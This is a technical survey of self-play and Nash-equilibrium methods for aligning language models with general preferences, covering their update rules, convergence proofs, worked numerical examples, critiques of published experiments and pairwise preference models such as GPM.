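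Every method in the table also needs extra responses that a reward model does not. Swamy and colleagues point out that scoring one response to a prompt by comparison requires generating at least one more.

The papers' step sizes need converting before they can be compared. The DNO and INPO papers invert the step size. The SPO paper's margins cover twice the range of a win rate, so a step size of η = 10 in this report corresponds to η = 5 in that paper.

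### Where the mixture comes from

In the regularized game, a response earns its win rate minus τ · log( π_t(y) / μ(y) ). Putting that payoff into multiplicative weights gives

π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) − ητ · log( π_t(y) / μ(y) ) ) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

The right-hand side is INPO's update, so INPO is multiplicative weights with the KL penalty included in the payoff. With τ = 0 the two are identical. Zhang and colleagues include π_t in the anchor to keep the updates stable and μ to help avoid reward hacking. Their experiments used η = 200 and τ = 1/600, which gives μ a weight of one third in the anchor.

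When η = 1/τ, the weight on μ is 1, so the mixture equals μ. INPO then moves directly to the best regularized reply to π_t, and Nash-MD, whose opponent is also the mixture, becomes IPO with μ as the fixed opponent. The step sizes in Nash-MD's convergence theorem start at this value, so the algorithm's first step is an IPO step.

### One step in numbers

If the current policy in the A–B–C example is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, with a uniform μ, η = 1 and τ = 0.5, the mixture is 46.4% A and 26.8% each of B and C.

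| Update | Anchor | Opponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (current policy) | – | – | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Multiplicative weights (SPO, DNO, SPPO) | π_t | π_t | 0.623 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Regularized mirror descent (INPO) | Mixture | π_t | 0.488 | 0.235 | 0.276 |
| Nash-MD | Mixture | Mixture | 0.489 | 0.246 | 0.266 |

A wins 54% of the time against the current policy, C wins 52% and B wins 36%. Multiplicative weights therefore raises A's probability further, lowers B's and barely changes C's.

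INPO uses the same three win rates but a different anchor. A is three times as likely as C under the current policy but only √3 ≈ 1.7 times as likely under the mixture, so A's share falls to 48.8% even though it has the highest win rate.

Nash-MD uses the same anchor as INPO, but its win rates differ because they are computed against the mixture, which produces A less often than the current policy does. B loses to A 80% of the time, so its win rate rises from 36% to 41%. C usually beats A, so its win rate drops from 52% to 49%.

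In this example, the choice of anchor changes A's probability by more than 13 percentage points, while the choice of opponent changes no response's probability by much more than one. The gap between Nash-MD and INPO also shrinks quickly as steps get smaller. Their opponents differ by an amount proportional to ητ, and the update multiplies the resulting difference in win rates by η, so the log-probabilities differ by an amount of order η²τ. With η = 0.1, the gap is about 0.01 percentage points. Nash-MD's opponent mainly improves the convergence proof. Munos and colleagues note that MTPO, an algorithm for multi-turn conversations, uses the same update as INPO, but that its proven convergence speed depends on the smallest probability μ gives to any response it can produce. Nash-MD's bound avoids this dependence.

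Online IPO only approximates the update in INPO's row. If the policy is a table with one logit per response, the average gradient step changes each logit by the amount mirror descent would, times the response's current probability. The logit of a good response that the policy rarely gives therefore rises much more slowly than under mirror descent. A neural network shares its parameters between responses, so this is only a rough guide to what happens in a language model.

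### Fitting the multiplicative-weights update

Swamy and colleagues show that SPO's update reduces to multiplicative weights when the whole response counts as one action. In that case, SPO, DNO and SPPO have the same ideal next policy, but they differ in how they train a network to match it.

SPO's practical version uses policy gradients. Rosset and colleagues observe that PPO, as used in RLHF, in effect minimizes KL(π ‖ h), where h is the ideal next policy. That divergence is an average over π's own responses, so PPO has to keep sampling during training. The regression methods measure the error on responses already sampled from π_t.

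Define the error of a response as

e(y) = log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η · P(y ≻ π_t)

When π is the ideal next policy, the error e(y) equals −log Z_t for every response. A regression can therefore either push the errors of two responses together, as DNO's theoretical loss does with a cross-entropy, or push each error toward an estimate of −log Z_t, as SPPO does with a squared error and the estimate −η/2.

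*REBEL* (2024) combines the squared error with pairs. REBEL stands for "reinforcement learning via regressing relative rewards". It is a general reinforcement learning algorithm for models that generate text or images, and it needs neither the extra networks nor the clipping that PPO uses for stability. In each round it collects pairs of responses from the current policy and fits the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards:

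L(π) = average of ( (1/η) · [ log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_t(y′) ) ] − [ r(y) − r(y′) ] )²

The paper uses ordinary rewards and leaves preference models to future work. If the reward is the win rate P(y ≻ πₜ), the loss becomes the average of (e(y) − e(y′))², divided by η².

This version of REBEL is closely related to SPPO. For two independent responses from π_t, the average of (e(y) − e(y′))² is twice the variance of e. SPPO's loss is the average of (e(y) + η/2)², which equals the variance of e plus the square of the average of e(y) + η/2. Because π_t wins half the time against itself, that average is −KL(π_t ‖ π). So

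SPPO loss = ½ · average of (e(y) − e(y′))² + KL(π_t ‖ π)²

SPPO's loss is REBEL's loss with win rates as the rewards, plus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. On a finite sample, the penalty is the square of the average log-ratio between the new and current policies' probabilities for the sampled responses. It discourages updates that make all the sampled responses less likely, which pairwise losses allow.

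Near its minimum, DNO's cross-entropy loss behaves like REBEL's squared error multiplied by a factor between about 0.10 and 0.125. Far from the minimum, the cross-entropy grows linearly with the error while the squared loss grows quadratically, so a few badly fitted pairs affect DNO less. INPO without its KL term is even closer to REBEL than DNO is. Its loss has the same minimizer as REBEL's loss applied to win rates, but it uses a single comparison in place of the two win rates.

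### Iterative DPO

Rosset and colleagues think that a well-designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium. Wu and colleagues object that DPO is not inherently iterative and has not been proven to reach it. How closely DPO's update resembles multiplicative weights depends on how developers run it.

Suppose that each round draws independent pairs from π_t, has an annotator compare them, and minimizes the DPO loss with π_t as the reference. The exact solution is

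π_next(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( s_t(y) / β )

where s_t(y) is the Bradley–Terry score that best fits the comparisons from that round. This is the common formula with a fitted score in place of the win rate. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so when most comparisons are fairly even, differences in score are about four times the differences in win rate. Iterative DPO then approximates multiplicative weights with a step size of 4/β.

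The approximation is good in the A–B–C example, even though the preferences are cyclic and one of them is 80–20. With β = 4, which corresponds to η = 1, iterative DPO moves the policy to 62.4% A, 17.2% B and 20.4% C, each within about 0.1 percentage points of the multiplicative-weights row in the table. With the more usual β = 0.1, the step size is about 40, and the two updates give A probabilities of 87.2% and 87.0%.

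The approximation fails for lopsided comparisons. If the policy gives two responses equally often and one beats the other 60% of the time, their scores differ by 0.41, and four times the difference in win rate is 0.40. At 99%, the two values are 4.60 and 1.96. If one response always wins, the score difference has no limit, the weakness IPO was designed to fix. An annotator that always gives the same verdict on a given pair produces this kind of data, even where people would be divided.

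If many of the pairs come from a teacher model or an old dataset, the fitted scores reflect win rates against that mix of responses instead of against π_t. If the reference stays at μ, each round recomputes the policy with μ as the anchor. If the annotator's choices follow a fixed Bradley–Terry reward r, s_t equals r up to a constant in every round. Iterative DPO then makes the same update as REBEL with that reward and a step size of 1/β.

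At the very start of a round, however, none of this depends on how lopsided the comparisons are. With π_t as the reference and independent pairs from π_t, the average DPO gradient points in the direction

average over y from π_t of ( P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) · ∇ log π(y)

SPPO, REBEL on win rates, and INPO without its KL term all start in the same direction, the policy gradient of the win rate, and DNO's theoretical loss starts in nearly the same one. The directions diverge only as the policy moves away from π_t, which it may not do by much in one epoch at a low learning rate. The choice of pairs may matter more in practice than the choice of loss, since SPPO, INPO and DNO all favor pairs with a clear winner and so don't follow this average direction exactly.

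## Making the final policy converge (2024 to 2025)

Developers usually deploy only the last model from training, but the guarantees for SPO, DNO and SPPO cover an equal mixture of every policy from training. With only three rounds, this is a small problem. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues on the INPO team, points out that one can deploy the mixture itself. But the bounds become useful only after far more rounds, and storing hundreds of models is impractical. From late 2024, several groups therefore looked for updates whose last policy converges.

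### Why multiplicative weights keeps circling

Suppose the equilibrium π★ of the original game gives every response positive probability. No response beats π★ more than half the time, and responses drawn from π★ win against it exactly half the time on average. So every response wins exactly half the time against π★, and so does every policy.

Now take the logarithm of the multiplicative-weights update and average it over responses from π★. The KL distance from the equilibrium to the policy changes by

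KL(π★ ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π★ ‖ π_t) = log( average over y from π_t of exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) ) ) − η/2

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, which is η/2 because π_t wins half the time against itself. The distance therefore never shrinks. It stays the same only if every response has the same win rate against π_t, in which case π_t is already an equilibrium. This holds for any step size, including one that decreases during training.

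In the A–B–C example, when the policy updates from 60% A, 20% B and 20% C with η = 1, the logarithm is 0.5024, so the KL distance grows by 0.0024, from 0.2318 to 0.2342. Close to the equilibrium, the policy circles it about once every 63 updates, and the distance grows by about 1% per update, or 87% per lap. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 630 updates and increases the distance by 6.5%. The average of the policies can still converge because the laps surround the equilibrium.

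The proof depends on π★ giving every response a positive probability. If one response beats all the others, π★ always gives that response and wins more than half the time against any other policy, so multiplicative weights with a small enough step does converge. If π★ mixes a few responses out of millions, the updates can first make the losing responses rare and then cycle among the rest. So whether a language model's final policy cycles depends on whether preferences among the best answers are cyclic.

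### What a fixed reference policy does

The KL penalty stops the circling. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, prove this for ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game, which is INPO's update. Let π_τ be the equilibrium of the game with penalty τ. If training starts from μ and the step size η is at most τ / (τ² + 1/2), then after t updates

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^t · KL(π_τ ‖ μ)

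This is a linear rate, meaning the distance shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step, whereas the earlier bounds for INPO and Nash-MD fall only at a rate of 1/T. The result assumes exact win rates and a separate adjustable probability for each response.

For INPO's τ = 1/600, the condition on the step size allows η only up to about 1/300, but the INPO experiments used η = 200. Even in the A–B–C example, which is much milder than the worst case, exact INPO updates with that τ converge only for η below about 0.33. At η = 200, they would jump between policies that each give a single response nearly every time.

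Regularization also moves the equilibrium, but a smaller τ moves it less. A developer could therefore choose a very small τ and accept slow training. Liu and colleagues' bound puts the number of updates needed to get within ε of the original equilibrium this way on the order of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Moving the reference

The alternative is to keep τ moderate, solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. Optimization theorists call this the conceptual prox method, and Perolat and colleagues used the same idea in 2022 to train a program that plays the board game Stratego. If π_k is the reference in round k, the exact solution satisfies

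π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_{k+1}) / τ )

This is multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/τ, except that responses now have to beat the next policy instead of the current one. Repeating the earlier calculation with the new opponent gives

KL(π★ ‖ π_{k+1}) − KL(π★ ‖ π_k) = − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) − ( P(π★ ≻ π_{k+1}) − 1/2 ) / τ

Neither term on the right can be positive, so the distance falls whenever the policy moves. In the A–B–C example with τ = 1, the next policy is 62.1% A, 17.3% B and 20.6% C, while multiplicative weights gives 62.3%, 17.3% and 20.4%. The probabilities differ by only about 0.2 percentage points, but the distance falls by 0.0023 instead of rising by 0.0024 as it does with multiplicative weights.

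With a smaller τ, each round makes more progress, but each regularized game is harder to solve. Near the equilibrium of the example, one round reduces the KL distance by 1% when τ = 1, by half when τ = 0.1 and by 99% when τ = 0.01. With the best step size, mirror descent can halve its distance to the regularized equilibrium in one update when τ = 0.1, but needs about 70 updates when τ = 0.01.

Two groups independently brought this method to language models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the reference policy a magnet, following an earlier algorithm named magnetic mirror descent. Within each regularized game, with m as the magnet, their method (MPO) chooses the policy π that maximizes

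P(π ≻ π_t) − τ · KL(π ‖ m) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

The solution is the same as INPO's, but with m in place of μ and a step size of η / (1 + ητ). For small enough η, each update shrinks the distance to the regularized equilibrium by a factor of 1 + ητ. After a fixed number of updates, the current policy becomes the new magnet.

COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) leaves the choice of inner algorithm open. Liu and colleagues use INPO and describe versions with SPPO, REBEL and GRPO. They note that DeepSeek-R1's developers replaced the reference policy every 400 steps of GRPO. That procedure would be close to COMAL if it used win rates as the reward.

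Both papers prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they differ in how exactly each regularized game must be solved. Liu and colleagues object that MPO's main theorem requires exact solutions, which take infinitely many updates, whereas theirs allows an error in round t that shrinks like 1/t⁴. Wang and colleagues do have an appendix theorem for approximate solutions, with a duality gap that falls like 1/√N after N rounds. But its proof measures distance by squared differences and needs a smooth regularizer, and the entropy behind the KL divergence is not smooth when probabilities approach zero. The objection therefore still holds for the KL version, which is the one people would use in practice.

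COMAL's theorem gives no convergence rate for the sequence of references, and it requires the KL error in round t to be below a tiny constant times 1/t⁴. In the A–B–C example with a uniform starting policy, the first-round error must be below about 10⁻³⁰. Mirror descent converges linearly, so it can reach that accuracy in a game with three responses, but sampling noise rules it out for a language model.

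The theorem also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild, and it is weaker than the assumption of bounded log-ratios in the DNO and INPO papers. It still seems implausible for a language model, since the initial model can produce nonsense that loses to everything, and maximal lotteries usually include only a few options. The proof of convergence depends on this assumption, but the proof that the distance to an equilibrium never grows does not.

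MPO's practical algorithm departs from its theorem in a more basic way. To save memory, it samples the opposing responses from the magnet and replaces both together. Between replacements the policy is therefore learning the best regularized reply to a fixed opponent, as in IPO, instead of the regularized equilibrium. If it learns that reply fully, the result is

π_next(y) ∝ m(y) · exp( P(y ≻ m) / τ )

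which is multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/τ, the update that cannot converge when the equilibrium includes every response. The experiments used τ = 0.2 and 0.3, or steps of about 5 and 3.

### Nash Prox and the stability of online IPO

Tiapkin and colleagues use the same technique in Nash Prox to find a different target, the equilibrium of the regularized game with the original μ. They chose this target because, in their view, developers want to stay near a model that already follows instructions. An analysis of online IPO led them to add a moving reference.

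Most proofs in this literature treat the policy as a table. Tiapkin and colleagues instead allow policies with general parameters, and make assumptions about how the parameters affect the policy. The most important assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, is that the gradient is large whenever the policy does much worse than its best regularized reply. A table of softmax logits satisfies this condition if the probabilities stay away from zero, but for a transformer the condition has to be assumed.

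Under these conditions, online IPO with exact gradients converges at a linear rate if τ · m ≥ G², where m is the constant in the gradient condition and G measures how fast the policy changes with its parameters. Convergence is difficult because each update changes the opponent, and with it the best reply that defines the policy's shortfall. A strong penalty keeps that best reply from changing too quickly. For noisy gradients, the proof requires batches that grow during training.

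Tiapkin and colleagues say they do not know whether the condition is necessary or a by-product of the proof. When the policy is a table of logits, it looks at least partly like a by-product. Near the equilibrium, small enough steps along the exact gradient are stable for any positive τ, because the rotating part of the update cancels out of the change in squared distance to it, leaving only the pull of the penalty. This argument does not cover large steps, policies far from the equilibrium, or networks with shared parameters.

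The remedy is a second penalty, of strength τ′, for moving away from the previous round's policy π_k. The exact solution of each round is

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ μ(y)^( τ/(τ+τ′) ) · π_k(y)^( τ′/(τ+τ′) ) · exp( P(y ≻ π_{k+1}) / (τ+τ′) )

INPO with a step size of 1/(τ+τ′) starts from the same geometric mixture but uses π_k as the opponent. Each round of Nash Prox divides the KL distance to the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + τ/(2τ′), apart from an error due to solving the round inexactly. Because τ′ can be as large as the inner algorithm needs, τ no longer has to exceed a minimum. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons for a single prompt and 1/ε⁴ for a distribution of prompts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Online IPO takes the same order of comparisons in each case when its stability condition holds.

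The deep-learning version of Nash Prox has no separate rounds. Its loss is the online IPO loss plus the second penalty, with π_k replaced by a copy of the network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's. Nash-EMA-PG also kept an averaged network but used it as the opponent, whereas in Nash Prox the policy plays against itself and the penalty keeps it close to the averaged network.

### Looking one step ahead

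Solving a whole game to find the next policy is expensive. The extragradient method, which dates from 1976, guesses the next policy with an ordinary update, then returns to the starting point and repeats the update against the guess. On the original game the two steps are

π_guess(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_guess) )

In the A–B–C example with η = 1, the second step comes within about 0.02 percentage points of the exact proximal solution, and the distance to the equilibrium again falls by 0.0023.

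Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), by Zhou and colleagues, applies this idea to the regularized game. Both steps start from the mixture π_t^(1−ητ) · μ^(ητ) instead of π_t. With exact win rates and a tabular policy, the last policy converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium, with the distance shrinking by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. Ordinary mirror descent also converges linearly, but in the worst case its step size must shrink with τ. EGPO's step size can stay constant, so getting within ε of the original equilibrium by choosing a small τ takes about 1/ε updates instead of 1/ε², ignoring logarithms.

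Zhou and colleagues also derive an implementation from the gradient of an IPO-style loss, which avoids solving an inner optimization problem at every step. Tiapkin and colleagues object that the exact version requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, almost all of which are gibberish. They add that gradient noise leaves an error proportional to the noise's variance divided by τ², so EGPO's analysis also implicitly relies on growing batches.

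Extragradient needs two sets of samples per update, one from the current policy and one from the guess. Optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO), which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, needs only one, because it predicts the next win rates from the last ones. It targets the original game, without a KL penalty. Two policies take part, the one that generates responses (π_t) and an auxiliary one (π′_t):

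π′_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_{t+1}(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

The auxiliary policy accumulates all past win rates, as multiplicative weights does, and the second line counts the latest ones twice. Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · [ 2 · P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}) ] )

A response whose win rate is falling therefore loses probability sooner than under multiplicative weights, which damps the circling. In practice, ONPO fits both policies to the same batch of comparisons using INPO's squared loss, so it never estimates a win rate.

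Zhang and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the duality gap of the average policy falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T. They also prove that the last policy converges at a linear rate if the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8. The uniqueness condition usually holds, since games with several equilibria are rare. But the speed depends on the game. In the A–B–C example at η = 1/8, halving the KL distance takes about 4,400 updates.

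The constant in the first result also looks wrong. With D as the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one, the printed bound is 4√D / T at a step size of 1/2 (for D above 1/4). Suppose there are two responses, the better one always wins, and the starting policy gives it a log-probability of −100, so D = 100. Each update raises its log-odds by 1/4, so after 200 updates the better response is still extremely rare and the gap is close to 1, but the bound is 0.2. The standard argument gives a bound of order D/T, which keeps the 1/T rate but replaces √D with D.

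Looking ahead works only for moderate step sizes. The table shows the long-run change per update in the KL distance near the equilibrium of the A–B–C game, without a penalty toward μ. For the proximal update, η stands for 1/τ.

| Update | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | +1% | +100% |
| Proximal (exact next policy as opponent) | −1% | −50% |
| Extragradient | −1% | No change |
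| Optimistic | −1% | +273% |

The proximal update works with any step size, but its inner games take more computation. The next table compares the guarantees for the last policy.

| Method | Equilibrium reached | Rate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Original game | Linear within each regularized game, no rate overall with KL | Tabular policy, exact win rates, each game solved exactly |
| COMAL | Original game | Linear within each regularized game, no rate overall | Tabular policy, exact win rates, games solved approximately, an equilibrium that includes every response |
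| Nash Prox | Regularized game | Linear over rounds, up to the error in each round | Parametrized policy with regularity conditions, noisy gradients |
| EGPO | Regularized game | Linear | Tabular policy, with an added error if gradients are noisy |
| ONPO | Original game | Linear, at a speed that depends on the game | Tabular policy, exact win rates, unique equilibrium |

### Tests on small games

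Liu and colleagues tested convergence in a game with three responses, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium gives a and c a probability of 4/11 each and b 3/11. Every algorithm started from 20% a, 50% b and 30% c. With plenty of samples per update, iterative IPO and SPPO spiralled away from the equilibrium, and iterative DPO cycled between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. INPO settled at the regularized equilibrium, so its gap from the original equilibrium stayed constant. COMAL used τ = 0.1 and η = 0.3, with 200 reference policies and 25 inner updates for each, and its gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹.

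Those 25 updates only about halve the distance to each regularized equilibrium, so the method can work with much less accurate solutions than its theorem requires. The INPO result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller τ would have reduced INPO's gap.

Tiapkin and colleagues ran a harder synthetic test in which preferences depend on a random context, as they would on a prompt, and a neural network learns the policy. They compared Nash Prox with online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO over 25 random seeds, measuring each policy's shortfall in the regularized game. Nash Prox, with τ′ set to ten times τ, came closest to the equilibrium. The shortfall of the other methods did not decrease steadily, online DPO diverged, and EGPO's single lookahead step was not enough to stabilize training. EGPO's linear convergence rate holds for a tabular policy and may not carry over to neural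 networks.

### Tests on language models

The language-model experiments again report win rates and benchmark scores instead of duality gaps, and these can improve for reasons unrelated to convergence.

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts for three rounds and scored its answers with a separate cost model, where lower means safer. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the average cost fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and then −11.38. A run without self-play on the same number of prompts reached −4.18. GPT-4o preferred the final MPO model to the supervised one on 79.5% of test questions and the supervised one on 9.6%. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results.

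Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, which makes preference cycles unlikely. The benefit of updating the reference policy may therefore come from letting the policy move further from its starting point. General ability improved much less. Four rounds on Llama-3-8B raised the average over six academic benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

One comparison in the paper shows how little an equivalence between exact updates can mean in practice. MPO-RT puts the KL penalty into the reward instead of the loss, which in theory gives the same algorithm with an adjusted step size. After three rounds its cost was −4.81, against −11.38 for MPO. (Wang and colleagues also used a penalty ten times smaller for MPO-RT, so the place of the penalty is not the only difference.)

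Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to allow for cyclic preferences. Their annotator averages the win probabilities of two Bradley–Terry reward models, which can produce cycles even though neither model has them on its own. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds, or three passes through the UltraFeedback prompts, and COMAL updated its reference policy after every pass. They then used the same annotator to judge answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. The table shows how often COMAL's final model won.

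| Opponent | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2 | 56.9 |
| INPO | 64.2 | 57.9 |

Using the training annotator as the judge makes sense here because its preferences define the game. But an equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against any other policy, and the comparison covers only a handful of models trained on the same prompts. On Llama, COMAL beat iterative IPO but won less often against the starting model than iterative IPO did (90.4% versus 94.2%). This fits the idea that the equilibrium is not the policy that beats a weak opponent most often.

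The Llama comparison is also uneven because COMAL used a step size of 500 for the first pass and 10 for the other two, a schedule the baselines did not get. INPO and iterative IPO collapsed after six rounds at a step size of 500. With a step size of 10, they stayed stable for all 18 rounds but ended up weaker against COMAL. On Qwen, every method was stable at a step size of 500, so COMAL's leads of 7 to 8 points there are better evidence for moving the reference periodically. However, 500 is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than the theorem for the inner algorithm allows.

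The evidence for Nash Prox on language models is more limited. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter annotator and used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time. The margins of error were 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence, but they again exclude variation between training runs. Online DPO had diverged in the synthetic game but beat online IPO here 52.8% of the time, so instability on cyclic toy preferences evidently doesn't reliably predict how a method ranks on ordinary prompts.

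This comparison omits EGPO and Nash-MD because each configuration would have taken on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours. Nash-MD was slow because it had to sample from the geometric mixture, and EGPO because the published code repeatedly unloaded and reloaded the optimizer. The main language-model evidence for EGPO is therefore still Zhou and colleagues' own test on Gemma-2-2B, where they report that it beat the baselines in pairwise comparisons.

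Zhang and colleagues report that ONPO beats the strongest baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0 by a relative 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. Optimism is very unlikely to have damped any circling in the three or so rounds they describe as typical. ONPO's first update is a multiplicative-weights update with twice the step size, and its second still gives the latest win rates double weight, so part of the gain may come from larger steps.

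## The preference model (2024 to 2026)

The convergence proofs assume the comparison probabilities are given. In training, an annotator supplies them, so the game can include only preferences the annotator can express.

### Three kinds of annotator

A trained pairwise model takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs the probability that one response beats the other. PairRM, the annotator in SPPO, joins the three texts with separators and puts a classifier on the last token. Munos and colleagues instead wrote a prompt that asks for "1" or "2" and trained one output logit to represent the log-odds that the first summary wins. A prompted language model, such as GPT-4 Turbo in the DNO experiments, needs no further training. Both trained and prompted models can produce cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

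The third kind is an ordinary reward model whose scores the developer turns into probabilities, P(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ). This makes the game transitive. If r(y) is higher than r(y′), y is more likely than y′ to beat any given response, and so has a higher win rate against every policy. The ranking of responses by win rate is therefore the same in every round, and the unregularized equilibrium is to always give the highest-scoring response.

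Mixing reward models can reintroduce cyclic preferences, but an equal average of two models cannot. Let a be A's score minus B's under the first model, and b the same difference under the second. The averaged probability that A is preferred exceeds one half when σ(a) + σ(b) > 1, which happens exactly when a + b > 0. So A beats B when its two scores have the higher total, and a ranking by total cannot contain a cycle. The COMAL experiments averaged two reward models with equal weights to allow for cyclic preferences, but the resulting annotator could not have produced any. Unequal weights or a third model would have made cycles possible.

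### Order effects

The game requires P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1. A reward model satisfies this automatically, but a model that reads one response after the other does not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, explain that position encodings and causal attention treat the two places differently, and that the output stays highly asymmetric even after developers shuffle the order during training. (This is a different group from the INPO team. Two of its members also worked on SPPO.)

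Suppose an annotator assigns a 70% win probability to whichever of two equally good responses comes first, and the program always puts the response it is scoring first. The policy's measured win rate against itself is then 0.7. SPPO subtracts 1/2 from each win rate, so nearly every response the model wrote would get a positive target, and training would try to raise its probability. Pairwise losses cancel a constant bias like this one, but not a bias that varies between responses.

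The usual remedy is to ask twice. If p(y, y′) is the probability that the annotator gives to the first response listed, the average

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ · [ p(y, y′) + 1 − p(y′, y) ]

satisfies the requirement by construction, at twice the cost.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues build the symmetry into the model instead. Their General Preference Model (GPM) reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs a short vector instead of one number. With two coordinates, (a, b) for y and (a′, b′) for y′, the score is

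s(y ≻ y′) = a · b′ − b · a′

and the win probability is σ(s). Longer vectors have several such pairs of coordinates, and the model adds up their scores. Swapping the responses flips the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win probabilities always sum to one.

Two coordinates are enough for the A–B–C example, with A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 1.386) and C = (−0.319, −0.405). The score of A over B is 1 × 1.386 − 0 × (−1) = 1.386, and σ(1.386) = 0.8. The same formula gives 0.847 for B over C and 0.405 for C over A, which σ converts to the required 70% and 60%. If one draws the vectors as arrows from a common point, each response beats those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so three arrows spread around the circle form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second coordinate is the same for every response.

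A GPM with enough coordinates can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For an even number of responses, one coordinate per response is enough. The experiments used two to eight coordinates for all possible answers, so a trained GPM can reproduce only some of these sets. It also scales every vector to length one for stability. With two coordinates, this rules out the exact fit above, because A's log-odds over B are larger than the other two log-odds combined. Four coordinates make the exact fit possible again, because the second pair can make up the rest of each vector's length.

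The main practical benefit of the GPM is that it requires less computation. Comparing K responses with each other takes K forward passes with the GPM and K(K − 1)/2 with a pairwise model, or twice that to cancel order effects. For SPPO's five responses, that is 5 passes against 10 or 20, and for a hundred responses it is 100 against 4,950 or 9,900.

To test cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. They switched criteria between pairs, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. The GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons in all four datasets. A Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63%, close to the maximum of 67% for any ranking, which can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test shows that the GPM can fit cycles, but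 not how often people have cyclic preferences, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria.

GPM's advantage on ordinary data is smaller than it first appeared. RewardBench measures how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. Zhang and colleagues reported 74.9% for Bradley–Terry and 82.3% for the best GPM, both with Gemma-2B as the base. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, retrained both and got 79.8% and 81.0%. At matching vector lengths, their GPM scores were within a point of Zhang's, so most of the earlier gap came from a weak baseline. Both teams found gains of about one point with Llama-3.1-8B.

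Zhang and colleagues then ran SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each kind of annotator. With 2-billion-parameter annotators, switching from the reward model to the GPM raised the third-round raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 42.1% to 45.6%. But it lowered the LC win rate from 40.0% to 36.1% and made the answers 17% longer. Training with the GPM gave a lower LC win rate in five of the six comparisons across rounds and annotator sizes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the GPM favors answers that address several aspects of a prompt, but it may equally have learned a stronger preference for length.

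General preference optimization is a variant of SPPO that replaces the win rate with the average log-odds s. This changes the game's payoffs as well as the algorithm. In the A–B–C example, the equilibrium moves from 33% A, 17% B and 50% C to 32% A, 15% B and 53% C, because log-odds give lopsided comparisons more weight. With the 8-billion-parameter GPM, average answer length grew from 1,959 to 3,249 over three rounds, and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 to 7.54.

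### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Huang and colleagues argue that a GPM mixes up two things that a developer may want to keep apart, overall quality and cyclic trade-offs. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model gives each response both a scalar and a vector:

s(y ≻ y′) = [ r(y) − r(y′) ] + [ GPM score of y over y′ ]

The split of preference scores into transitive and cyclic parts comes from a 2019 result by Balduzzi and colleagues on two-player games. Let f(y) be the average score of y against responses from some fixed distribution. The transitive part of the score of y against y′ is f(y) − f(y′). The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages to zero over the same distribution for every y.

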